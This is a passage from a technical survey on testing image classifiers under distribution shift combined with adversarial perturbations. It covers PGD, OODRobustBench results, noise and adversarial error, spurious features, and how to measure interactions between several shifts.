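$$x^{k}=\Pi\big(x^{k-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(f(x^{k-1}),y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which way to move each colour value to raise the loss, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original picture, the projection $\Pi$ then brings it back within that limit. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it performs gradient ascent on the loss.

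Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under attack. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Ordinary networks score close to zero. In one experiment by Alhamoud and colleagues, a network with 94.7% accuracy on images from the source domain kept 1.6% under attack with $\epsilon=2/255$. Comparisons of robust accuracy therefore mostly involve networks that had adversarial training, in which the training images are also attacked.

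### Why the shift comes first

Suppose a program $T$ adds fog to a picture $x$. To test adversarial robustness on foggy pictures, one computes $T(x)$ and then adds an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$, so the model receives $T(x)+\delta$. The attack computes its gradients at the foggy picture, and $\epsilon$ limits the distance from $T(x)$.

Perturbing the image before corrupting it gives $T(x+\delta)$, which tests whether a perturbation computed for the clear image still works after a corruption such as fog is applied. It often won't, because cutting contrast to 40% also shrinks the perturbation to 40% of its original size, and blur averages away changes that alternate from pixel to pixel. A model could then get a high score because the corruption removed the attack.

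An attacker who expects the fog can instead choose $\delta$ to maximize $L(f(T(x+\delta)),y)$. This reasonably models someone who puts a sticker on a road sign before the fog arrives. But the bound on $\delta$ then applies to the original image, not the foggy one the classifier receives, so the scores aren't comparable with those from attacks applied after the fog. If the fog is random, the attacker also needs a perturbation that works for many fog patterns.

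When the shift is a new image source, there is no program $T$, so one can only attack the new images directly. The same is true of unseen subclasses, since no image operation turns a poodle into a Dalmatian. In every case, the attack should be the last step before the classifier. Saving the attacked images as JPEGs adds another corruption, which may weaken the attack.

### OODRobustBench

OODRobustBench, by Li and colleagues, applies adversarial perturbations to shifted data on a large scale. It covers networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each dataset, it has four natural shifts and the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types at five severities, which makes $4+15\times5=79$ shifted test sets. The total of 23 dataset shifts counts the 15 corruption types once and the four natural shifts separately for each dataset.

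For ImageNet, the natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (household objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints). For CIFAR-10, they are CIFAR10.1 and CIFAR10.2 (two attempts to repeat CIFAR-10's collection), CINIC (ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR size) and CIFAR10-R (shrunken ImageNet-R pictures).

The benchmark also includes six attacks that the network did not face in training. Two keep the usual kind of threat model but use a larger bound or a different norm. ReColor changes colours and StAdv moves pixels around. The other two, PPGD and LPA, limit the change with a learned measure of how similar two pictures look. Li and colleagues apply all six only to source pictures, so these attacks test a change in the threat model alone.

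Of the 706 networks, 187 came from public sources, and Li and colleagues trained the rest. Each network undergoes one attacked source test, 79 attacked shifted tests and six tests with unseen attacks, which makes about 60,700 evaluations across all the networks. AutoAttack, the standard group of strong attacks, would be too slow for this, so Li and colleagues use MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the public networks they checked, MM5's robust accuracies differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average, and the two also agreed closely on shifted pictures.

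| Setting | Bound | Networks | Mean drop on shifted data (points) | Mean drop under unseen attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 396 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 239 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 56 | 27 | 22 |

The remaining 15 networks had training for other kinds of attack or for corruptions.

### How the averages affect the ranking

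The score on shifted data is

$$R_{\text{ood}}(f)=\tfrac12\big(R_c(f)+R_n(f)\big),$$

where $R_c$ is the average over the 75 corrupted sets and $R_n$ is the average over the four natural ones. Each natural dataset therefore has a weight of 1/8 and each type of corruption 1/30. The overall score then averages $R_{\text{ood}}$ with the mean result on the six unseen attacks. These are seven of the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ networks, with robust accuracies in percent:

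| Training method | Source | Shifted data | Unseen attacks | Overall | Rank on source → overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 1 → 2 |
| AS | 69.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 2 → 1 |
| DKL | 67.7 | 42.4 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 3 → 4 |
| HAT | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 | 32.6 | 22 → 57 |
| AWP | 60.1 | 38.2 | 31.3 | 34.8 | 26 → 27 |
| HE | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 | 39.3 | 70 → 3 |
| FBF | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 111 → 112 |

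HE ranks third overall because of its results on unseen attacks. On shifted data, it ranks 17th of the 20 networks in the published table. Raising the weight of shifted data from 50% to 53% would drop it from third to fifth overall. AS's first place depends less on the weighting, since AS stays ahead of BDM unless shifted data gets more than about 91% of the weight.

The weights used in the score can also make a large failure look small, as they do for the HAT network. It lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, against an average of 9, and did nearly as badly under impulse and shot noise. Across the three noises it lost 98 more points in total than the average network, but each noise has a weight of only 1/30, so the extra loss lowers its score on shifted data by just 3.3 points. Without that extra loss, it would have scored about the same as AWP.

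The collapse doesn't seem to come from HAT itself, because it didn't happen in the three other versions of HAT in RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained networks. But networks trained with AutoAugment, a recipe for altering training pictures, consistently showed the same kind of drop. A user who expects noisy pictures would need the scores for each corruption to notice this drop.

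### What happens to robust accuracy

The CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy on source pictures fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on shifted ones. Part of this loss is unrelated to the attack, because ordinary accuracy also fell, from 93.2% to 76.0%. The share of correct answers that survive the attack (robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy) fell from 76% to 58%. So the shift caused more mistakes and also made the remaining correct answers easier to attack, with the second effect slightly larger. For the best ImageNet network, robust accuracy fell from 59.8% to 23.6%, and the loss of ordinary accuracy, from 78.9% to 45.8%, was the larger effect.

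Li and colleagues found that networks that are more robust on the source data lose more percentage points of robust accuracy under shift, which they describe as diminishing returns. But BDM keeps 63% of its robust accuracy on shifted data, while the much weaker FBF network keeps 58%, so the stronger network is still the better choice for shifted images.

For most shifts, source and target robustness lie close to a straight line, with $R^2$ above 0.9, so the line explains over 90% of the variation between networks. Ordinary accuracy on source pictures predicts target robustness poorly, and on CIFAR-10 the two showed no clear relationship. The line fit less well for noise, fog, contrast, CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-A, and on CIFAR-10 the fit weakened further for several shifts when Li and colleagues removed the poorer networks. They had trained many of those networks themselves, with varied architectures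 but only four training methods. The overall fit may therefore slightly overstate how well the line predicts the results of a new training method.

Extending the line to 100% source robustness predicts a ceiling of 43% on shifted ImageNet data, and of 66% and 71% in the two CIFAR-10 settings. I would treat these figures as showing how slowly gains carry over, not as real limits. No ImageNet network had reached 60% on the source, so the ImageNet prediction extends far beyond the data. The ceilings also depend on fitting the line to raw percentages, because a rising line on the logit scale, which Taori and colleagues use for effective robustness, always predicts 100% on the target when the source reaches 100%. The slopes are better supported. For fog on ImageNet, ten more points of source robustness bring only about one more point on foggy pictures.

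Most changes to training moved networks along the line rather than above it. For example, adding synthetic images to the training data of one CIFAR-10 network raised its robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on the source data and from 35.9% to 42.8% on shifted data, but the network rose less than half a percentage point relative to the line.

Alhamoud and colleagues had earlier trained networks on several image domains and attacked them on a new one, with $\epsilon=2/255$. The robustness that carried over to the new domain depended heavily on the dataset. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, 82% of an adversarially trained network's correct answers stayed correct under attack in the training domains, and 75% did in the new one. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, the share fell from 74% to 14%. A standard measure of visual similarity between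 the new and training pictures did not predict these differences well.

### Detecting a weak attack

Robust accuracy is only an upper estimate, because an attack can miss harmful changes. Li and colleagues tested ten networks with several attacks. On unshifted data, a network trained with MART scored 62.6% against 100 steps of PGD but 56.3% against AutoAttack. On shifted data, it scored 40.3% and 34.7%. PGD, the weaker attack, also distorted comparisons between networks. On shifted data, the MART network scored 2.5 points higher than another group's ResNet-18 under PGD, but only 0.1 points higher under AutoAttack.

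Some defences make the problem much worse by flattening the gradients that PGD follows, so the attack has no useful direction to move in. Others add randomness or run their own optimization before classifying. OODRobustBench excludes all three kinds because researchers don't yet agree on how to attack some of them reliably.

Several checks can expose a weak attack:

- Run a stronger attack on a sample of the pictures, including shifted ones.
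- Increase the bound. With an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, the attacker can turn every picture plain grey, so any accuracy above guessing means the attack has failed.
- Compare it with random changes of the same size. If random changes cause more errors, the attack is not doing its job.
- Test the network on Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tried this on several ImageNet defences that only appeared to work because of vanishing gradients, and none of them improved accuracy on noisy pictures.

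Failing the noise test is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, because Ford and colleagues also found a digit classifier that had become more robust to small attacks without becoming more robust to noise.

### The link between noise and adversarial error

That test works because errors on noisy pictures and adversarial errors are closely related. Consider a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. If it gets a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy versions of a picture wrong when the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the nearest error lies at $\ell_2$ distance

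$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1% errors at $\sigma=0.1$, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 picture is much further away, at $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx5.5$. Random noise spreads its change over thousands of directions, few of which matter to the classifier, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into the direction that matters.

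Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that this formula held approximately for most test images. Training on noise also made networks somewhat more robust to attacks, and adversarial training improved results on noise.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which they use, applies directly to attacks on noisy pictures. Suppose a classifier's error rate on a picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\mu<\tfrac12$. Then at least half of the noisy versions lie within an $\ell_2$ distance of $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At $\sigma=0.1$, an error rate of three in ten million is enough to bring that distance within a bound of 0.5, so good accuracy on noisy pictures is far from enough for robustness to attacks on them. This result ignores the clipping of pixel values, and it holds for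 each picture separately, so a network can be robust on some pictures and fail on others.

In OODRobustBench's tests, CARD-Deck, the top method on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, had 83.5% accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 data without an attack and 0.5% with one. By contrast, adversarially trained networks lost an average of only 8 to 12 points of robust accuracy under the three types of noise, compared with 18 across all shifts.

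The link doesn't extend to every corruption. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy at the highest contrast severity from about 85% to 55%, and also lowered it in severe fog. Fog and contrast were among the worst shifts in OODRobustBench too, where they lowered robust accuracy by 30 and 32 points.

### Adversarial training and spurious features

Adversarial training can also make a network depend more on backgrounds and other features that only happen to accompany the label. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with a linear model. The output is $Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$, where the features $X$ and the noise $W$ are Gaussian. The true weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are nonzero only for core features, but spurious features correlate with the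 core ones. With squared error, the loss under attack for weights $\theta$ is

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=c_2\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2$. The attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights, measured in the norm $q$ that pairs with the attacker's norm $p$.

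In the extreme case, a linear model has one core feature and one spurious feature, and the two are always equal in training. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ then make identical predictions on the training data. Adversarial training against an $\ell_2$ attack penalizes the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, which is 1 for the first pair and about 0.71 for the second. It therefore favors splitting the weight, which forces the attacker to spread the budget over both features. If the spurious feature no longer matches the core one at test time, the second model loses half its signal.

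Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 whether or not the weight is split between the two features, so splitting it brings no benefit. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a weight of $\tfrac13$ on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions with a third of the penalty. Moayeri and colleagues therefore expect $\ell_\infty$ training to increase reliance on spurious features only when those features have a larger scale than the core ones.

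They then tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with $\ell_2$ perturbations and ten with $\ell_\infty$. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto new backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. The accuracy gap between these two kinds of background was larger than for a standard network in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks, but in only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. On Waterbirds, breaking the link between bird and background reduced accuracy more than it did for standard networks in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the $\ell_\infty$ networks. The evidence is strong for $\ell_2$ training and weak for $\ell_\infty$, roughly as the linear model predicts.

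Their comparison on natural data is less convincing. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than usual on ObjectNet, which changes backgrounds and viewpoints, but about the usual share on ImageNet-C, which doesn't. However, any network with low source accuracy tends to keep a smaller share of it, which could explain some of the ObjectNet result.

This finding is compatible with the link between noise and adversarial error. Noise alters both the object and the background but leaves their pairing intact, so a network that relies on both can still do well. The pairing can also help against attacks. When Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that colour partly revealed the label, robust accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation, as long as the test pictures had the same tint. High robust accuracy on source pictures can therefore come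 partly from a feature that no longer predicts the label after a shift.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find exceptions to the trade-off. They vary the strength of the spurious correlation and how easily a classifier can separate the classes using each feature. When the correlation is moderate, small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations in training can improve accuracy on balanced test data. When it is very strong, they can help only if the classes are easier to separate using the core feature than the spurious one. The experiments use linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data, so they don't show how often real images meet these conditions.

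### Attacks on unseen subclasses

OODRobustBench has no split with held-out subclasses. Its shifted datasets keep the same classes, and Li and colleagues state that they study changes in the inputs, not new classes. The mix of subclasses may still change by accident. For example, the dogs in CINIC come from ImageNet, so the mix of breeds probably differs from CIFAR-10's, but nobody controlled or measured this.

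No established benchmark appears to report robust accuracy on held-out subclasses, though several papers come close:

- Bai and colleagues split subclasses between training and test as BREEDS does. They found that adversarial training makes a network's weights for related classes more alike, and report that this helps it assign new subclasses to the right superclass.
- *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the coarse and fine labels of CIFAR to design attacks and defences, which is useful for attacking superclass predictions.
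- *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) perturbs pictures from outside the training distribution until the model assigns them to a chosen class. Unlike unseen subclasses, these can include pictures with no correct label on the list.
- *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trains versions of CLIP on attacked pictures from one dataset and attacks them on others, though few kinds of object there are likely to be new to CLIP.

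The missing test would be fairly easy to build, because Santurkar and colleagues have already trained networks adversarially on the BREEDS source subclasses. One could attack those networks on source and target pictures with the same bound $\epsilon$. Ordinary networks would be of little use, since they would probably score near zero on both. The attack would have to change the superclass, because a poodle that the network mistakes for a terrier is still correctly labelled "dog". A given $\epsilon$ may therefore do less damage than in the 1,000-class task, so scores on the two tasks shouldn't be compared.

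On the Living-17 target, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 can have a robust accuracy no higher than its ordinary accuracy, 55.8%. It is hard to predict from OODRobustBench how far below that it would fall, because new subclasses often bring new backgrounds. People usually photograph polar bears, one of the target subclasses, on snow or ice. If $\ell_2$ adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, it could protect the network against attacks on the kinds of bear it trained on but make polar bears harder to recognize even without an attack.

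## Combining several shifts in one design

To detect an effect that appears only when two shifts occur together, researchers need to score the same model on each shift alone, using the same images where possible.

### The full grid

A full grid has a test set, or cell, for every combination of the chosen shifts, including no shift. With noise and unseen subclasses, there are four cells: clean familiar subclasses, noisy familiar subclasses, clean unseen subclasses and noisy unseen subclasses. Adding an adversarial attack doubles the number to eight: one cell with no shift, three with one shift, three with two and one with all three.

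Accuracy under each single shift has to be measured in the same experiment as accuracy under the combination, as the tests of paired corruptions by Robey and colleagues illustrate. An ordinarily trained network classified 8.4% of ImageNet images correctly when contrast and fog both changed, and 50.3% when brightness and fog did. Another experiment in the paper gives 8.7% for fog alone, but the network there had different training data. Comparing the two experiments would make it look as if changing the brightness of a foggy image raises accuracy by more than 40 points.

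Crossing $n$ shifts at $\ell$ levels each, counting absence as a level, gives a grid of $\ell^n$ cells, or $2^n$ if each shift is either present or absent. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) crossed four kinds of perturbation at six levels each, which gives $6^4=1{,}296$ cells and, with 10,000 test images, about 13 million images to classify. Crossing all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at six levels would give about 470 billion cells, even if the corruptions were always applied in the same order.

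A grid of test conditions stays manageable if each picture receives at most one corruption. With ImageNet-C's corruptions, each picture then has 76 versions, one clean and 75 corrupted. Testing a Living-17 model on all 76 versions, with familiar and unseen subclasses and with and without an attack, gives 304 cells.

The computation needed also depends on whether a shift changes the training data or the test data. Noise and unseen subclasses change only the test images, so one trained model can be tested on every combination of them. A spurious correlation has to be in the training data, so each version of it requires training new models.

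### Measuring interaction

Two shifts interact if their combined loss differs from the sum of their separate losses. Let $A_0$ be accuracy with no shift, $A_s$ accuracy on unseen subclasses, $A_n$ accuracy under noise and $A_{sn}$ accuracy under both. The interaction is

$$I=(A_0-A_{sn})-\big[(A_0-A_s)+(A_0-A_n)\big]=A_s+A_n-A_0-A_{sn}.$$

A positive value means that the shifts cost more together than they do separately. Take an invented model with these accuracies:

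| | Familiar subclasses | Unseen subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 58% |
| Noisy | 75% | 40% |

Unseen subclasses lower the model's score by 32 points and noise lowers it by 15, so if the drops were additive, the model would score $90-32-15=43\%$ on the combination. It scores 40%, which is 3 points lower.

On the logit scale, the same result looks better than additive. The odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 on clean familiar pictures, 1.38 to 1 on unseen subclasses and 3 to 1 under noise. Adding logits means multiplying the changes in odds:

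$$9\times\frac{1.38}{9}\times\frac{3}{9}=0.46,$$

which corresponds to an accuracy of 31.5%. The model beats this prediction by 8.5 points.

The result is different again when losses are measured relative to accuracy without noise. On familiar subclasses, noise lowers accuracy from 90% to 75%, a relative loss of one sixth. The same relative loss on unseen subclasses would lower accuracy from 58% to $58\times\tfrac{75}{90}=48.3\%$. The measured accuracy is 40%, a relative loss of 31%.

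Each scale suits a different purpose. Percentage points suit someone who has to deal with every extra error. Relative accuracy compares how often noise turns a correct answer into a wrong one on the two kinds of picture. The logit scale helps when the starting accuracies are very different.

In this example, all three scales would give the interaction the same sign if the combined accuracy were below 31.5% or above 48.3%. Between those values, the sign depends on the scale. A paper that reports "the shifts compound" therefore needs to state all four accuracies and the scale it used, preferably one chosen before the results came in.

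An interaction is also harder to measure than a single accuracy because it includes the sampling error of four cells. With a separate set of 1,700 pictures for each cell, the margin of error on the 3-point interaction would be about 4.1 points. Using the same pictures in the clean and noisy cells cancels much of the sampling error. At best, if noise never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the margin would fall to about 2.5 points.

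With three shifts, each pair can interact, and the full combination can have a further effect beyond its pairs. If $L$ is the accuracy lost in a cell, this three-way interaction is

$$L_{abc}-L_{ab}-L_{ac}-L_{bc}+L_a+L_b+L_c.$$

It uses all eight cells, since every loss is relative to the unshifted one, so its margin of error is wider again.

### Floor effects

Accuracy can't fall much below the level of guessing, which limits how large a combined loss can be. Suppose the noise in the invented example were strong enough to lower accuracy on familiar subclasses to 25%. Adding the drops would predict $90-32-65=-7\%$ on noisy unseen subclasses. A model that guesses on Living-17 gets about 6%, so the result would be at least 13 points "better than additive" even if the model no longer recognized anything. Adding the drops on the logit scale never gives a negative accuracy, but here it gives 4.9%,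 which is also below the level of guessing.

Tasks with few labels reach this limit sooner, because random guessing is right half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Adversarial attacks cause a similar problem, since an ordinary network already scores near zero under attack and adding fog can hardly lower its accuracy further.

The simplest precaution is to choose severity levels at which the separate losses, added together, still leave accuracy well above guessing. This usually means using milder noise than in a test of noise alone. If a design needs severe levels, researchers should mark the cells where accuracy is near guessing and leave them out of any average interaction.

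A ceiling effect can also hide the damage from noise. A model that classifies almost every clean, familiar picture correctly and by a wide margin may lose no accuracy on those pictures when mild noise is added, yet lose accuracy on unseen subclasses, where many of its correct answers are close calls. This interaction affects anyone using the model, but it may reflect a general loss of margin more than any special link between noise and new subclasses.

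### Testing part of the grid

If three-way interactions are small, one can estimate most of a large grid from the unshifted cell, the single shifts and the pairs. That takes $1+n+n(n-1)/2$ cells instead of $2^n$, or 56 instead of 1,024 for ten shifts. With the three-way interaction set to zero, the prediction for any triple is $L_{abc}=L_{ab}+L_{ac}+L_{bc}-L_a-L_b-L_c$. Testing a few randomly chosen triples shows whether the assumption holds.

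In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) combined six changes to images: lower contrast, blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. Because order matters, these can form 1,950 sequences of two to six different changes. They tested all 30 pairs and sampled 40 of the 120 triples and 30 sequences each of four, five and six changes, for a total of 160 test sets. They trained models only on clean images and images with a single change.

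In that sample, the chance of being included falls from one in three for triples to about one in 24 for sequences of five or six. An average over the 160 test sets therefore gives short sequences much more weight than an average over all 1,950 would. Reporting accuracy separately for each number of changes, as Mason and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Their best method added a separate module to the network for each change, trained to undo that change's effect on the network's features. It consistently beat ordinary training and training that encouraged similar features for all versions of an image. But at test time it used the right modules for the changes in each image, which required information the other methods lacked. In practice, a system would first have to detect which changes were present.

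Random sampling estimates averages well but can miss the worst combinations of shifts. A search can target those, but it needs limits, because the most damaging combination is often one that simply destroys the image. Arif and colleagues therefore score each combination by how much it lowers accuracy and how closely the altered inputs resemble the originals. They look for the Pareto front, the set of combinations that no other combination beats on both scores. Their search starts with 110 random combinations, then repeatedly mixes and slightly changes the best ones.

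One of the four tests uses text. A language model called RoBERTa decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing after they have been altered by synonym replacements, typos, contractions and punctuation changes. The level, from 1 to 5, is the number of edits of each kind, so the design has the same controlled grid as the image test. But equal numbers of edits aren't equally severe, because replacing one word can change whether two questions match, while five punctuation changes usually can't. A measure of overlapping letters won't reliably detect this difference.

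Across the four tests and their similarity measures, the search had to evaluate between 36% and 89% of the 1,296 combinations to find the whole Pareto front. This was up to 2.15 times faster than the competing searches, but evaluating 89% of the combinations saves little compared with running the whole grid. The fronts included combinations of one to four perturbations, so a search restricted to single shifts would have missed some of the most informative failures.

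### Searching a set of plausible shifts

For shifts in how common certain attributes are, a search can sometimes do without new test images. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe each shift by a number $\delta_i$ that changes the log-odds of an attribute, such as glasses or a beard, given other attributes. A parametric robustness set contains all the distributions that these numbers can produce within a bound $\lambda$. The search looks for the largest average loss in the set,

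$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\lambda}\ \mathbb E_\delta[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

The bound applies to all the shifts together. With $\lambda=2$, changing one attribute alone can raise its probability from 50% to 88%. Spreading the same total evenly over 31 numbers would raise each from 50% to only about 59%.

Reweighting the source images gives an estimate of the loss at any $\delta$, but the estimate becomes erratic when a few rare images get very large weights. Thams and colleagues instead use a quadratic approximation around the source distribution,

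$$\mathbb E_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb E[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The vector $g$ holds the effect of each small shift alone, and the off-diagonal entries of $H$ hold the interactions between pairs of shifts. For two attributes whose log-odds shift by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, the entry is $H_{ij}=\operatorname{cov}(\ell,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j)$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference between an attribute's value and its expected value. It is positive if the model tends to err on images where both attributes differ from their expected values in the same direction. All these quantities can be computed from labelled source images, and efficient algorithms can find the maximum.

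To check the method, they trained a gender classifier on computer-generated faces with attributes modelled on CelebA. It classified 91.2% of source images correctly. With 31 shift parameters and $\lambda=2$, the worst shifts found lowered this to 87.4% on average. Among many other changes, a typical one raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. This shift reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. At $\lambda=8$, accuracy fell by 23 points on average.

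When the search used the reweighted estimate instead, it chose shifts with a predicted accuracy of 82.1% but a true accuracy of 88.9%, because it favoured shifts where sampling error made the loss look large. The quadratic approximation predicted 86.3% for the shifts it chose, much closer to the true 87.4%. The same selection effect applies to the lowest score in any large grid, so an author should retest the worst cell on new pictures before reporting it.

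Like other methods based on reweighting, this one can't cover kinds of image that are missing from the source data. BREEDS splits and newly added noise therefore lie outside any such robustness set, although a milder shift towards rare subclasses could lie inside one. Choosing the attributes and $\lambda$ also depends on outside knowledge, and a small worst-case loss is weak evidence of robustness if the set leaves out the shift that actually occurs.

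### Shifts made from labelled attributes

The most extensive study of combined shifts, by Jeon and colleagues, changes the training data and keeps the test data balanced. It uses three kinds of shift from Wiles and colleagues: spurious correlation, for which Jeon and colleagues make 1% of the training pictures counterexamples; low-data drift, where some values of an attribute are rare in training; and unseen data shift, where some values are absent from training.

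Five controlled datasets each have a label and three other attributes. In dSprites, a set of simple computer drawings, the label is the shape and the attributes are object colour, background colour and size. A combined shift might link each shape with one object colour and leave purple backgrounds out of training. The other datasets are Shapes3D (rendered solids), SmallNORB (photographs of toys), CelebA and DeepFashion (clothing).

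Each of the three kinds of shift can affect any of the three attributes, which gives nine cases with a single shift. Each of the three pairs of shifts can be assigned to two different attributes in six ways, which gives 18 more cases, and all three shifts can be assigned to different attributes in six ways. That makes 33 cases per dataset, or 165 across the five datasets. Three real-world datasets with uncontrolled shifts bring the number of source-target pairs to 168. The study tests 26 methods and, counting every setting tried, more than 100,000 models.

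Combined shifts usually lower accuracy more than single ones, and average accuracy tends to fall as the number of shifts grows. The main exception is spurious correlation, which alone lowers accuracy more than rare and unseen values combined. Adding rare or unseen values to it barely lowers accuracy further. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the hardest shift in a combination dominates the effect on accuracy.

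A floor effect could explain part of this. If a network learns only that red means square, it gets a third of the balanced dSprites test right, which is no better than guessing. On CelebA, where the label is male or female, a network that relies entirely on hair colour gets half right. The closer the spurious correlation brings accuracy to chance, the less another shift can lower it. The study compares average accuracies and does not calculate interactions, so it does not show how much of the dominance comes from the floor effect.

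The comparison by number of shifts also relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA, the only datasets where the training sets could be about the same size for every case. On Shapes3D, the spurious-correlation training set has 65 images and the low-data one has 624, so a lower score could come from having fewer images. The dSprites and CelebA training sets are also small, with about 1,090 and 225 images respectively. The DeepFashion test set has 80 images, which gives a margin of error of almost nine points at 80% accuracy.

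The next table shows average accuracy over all the shifts for the main groups of methods. "Pretrained" networks start from weights learned on ImageNet. The zero-shot models classify from a written prompt, without training on the dataset.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch (%) | Controlled, pretrained (%) | Real-world, from scratch (%) | Real-world, pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
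| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| Simple augmentation | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Methods against spurious correlation | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Methods for rare groups | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Single-domain generalization | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Out-of-distribution generalization | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |
| Zero-shot models | 82.3 | – | 32.2 | – |

Pretraining brought the largest gains, about 10 to 29 points on the controlled data, depending on the method. Simple augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes, did best among the trained groups on those data, with or without pretraining. Methods designed for one kind of shift often helped with the others too, but most gained little. Part of the gains from pretraining and augmentation is probably not specific to shifts, because a network with a few hundred training pictures benefits from better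 starting weights and more varied examples even without a shift. Augmentation also improved ResNet-18 when training and test data matched.

The benefit of augmentation on the real-world datasets is less clear. When trained from scratch, augmented networks scored slightly lower on average than either ResNet. With pretraining, they averaged 68.3%, far above ResNet-18 but only half a point above ResNet-50. According to the paper, every method is based on ResNet-18, but on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, the augmented networks used exactly as much memory as ResNet-50 and over three times as much as ResNet-18. If they were ResNet-50s, augmentation barely helped on the real-world datasets.

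The zero-shot models all date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o and Phi-3.5-vision among the newest. Their scores depended heavily on the prompt. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on dSprites, for example, ranged from 49% to 86%. The table uses the best prompt for each dataset, which favours these models slightly. GPT-4o mini scored exactly 50% on DeepFashion with all three prompts, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer to every picture.

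Their low real-world average seems to come largely from unfamiliar material such as satellite images and tumour tissue. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5's score on iWildCam rose from 4.6% to 91.1%. Neither the high scores on simple drawings nor the low ones on specialized images are good evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

The same framework can include corruption. In an extra test, Jeon and colleagues treated impulse noise, snow and elastic distortion as three yes-or-no attributes of CelebA pictures. Noise could then accompany one label in training, and a network might learn to use it as a clue to that label. Adding noise only to test pictures can't reveal this failure. The researchers caution that augmentation may have an unfair advantage here, since it can imitate the corruptions directly.

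### Adding image source and label proportions to BREEDS

In *RLSbench*, Garg and colleagues combine unseen subclasses with a new image source. Each of the four BREEDS tasks has four test sets, one for each combination of subclasses (familiar or unseen) and source (ImageNet or ImageNetV2). The design thus crosses a constructed shift in subclasses with a natural shift in image source.

The benchmark then changes how common each superclass is in the test data. It draws the new proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one:

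$$p_t(y)\sim\operatorname{Dir}(\beta),\qquad \beta_y=\alpha\,p_{t,0}(y),$$

where $p_{t,0}(y)$ is the original share of label $y$. The parameter $\alpha$ is 10, 3, 1 or 0.5, and smaller values give more uneven shares. A fifth level leaves the proportions unchanged.

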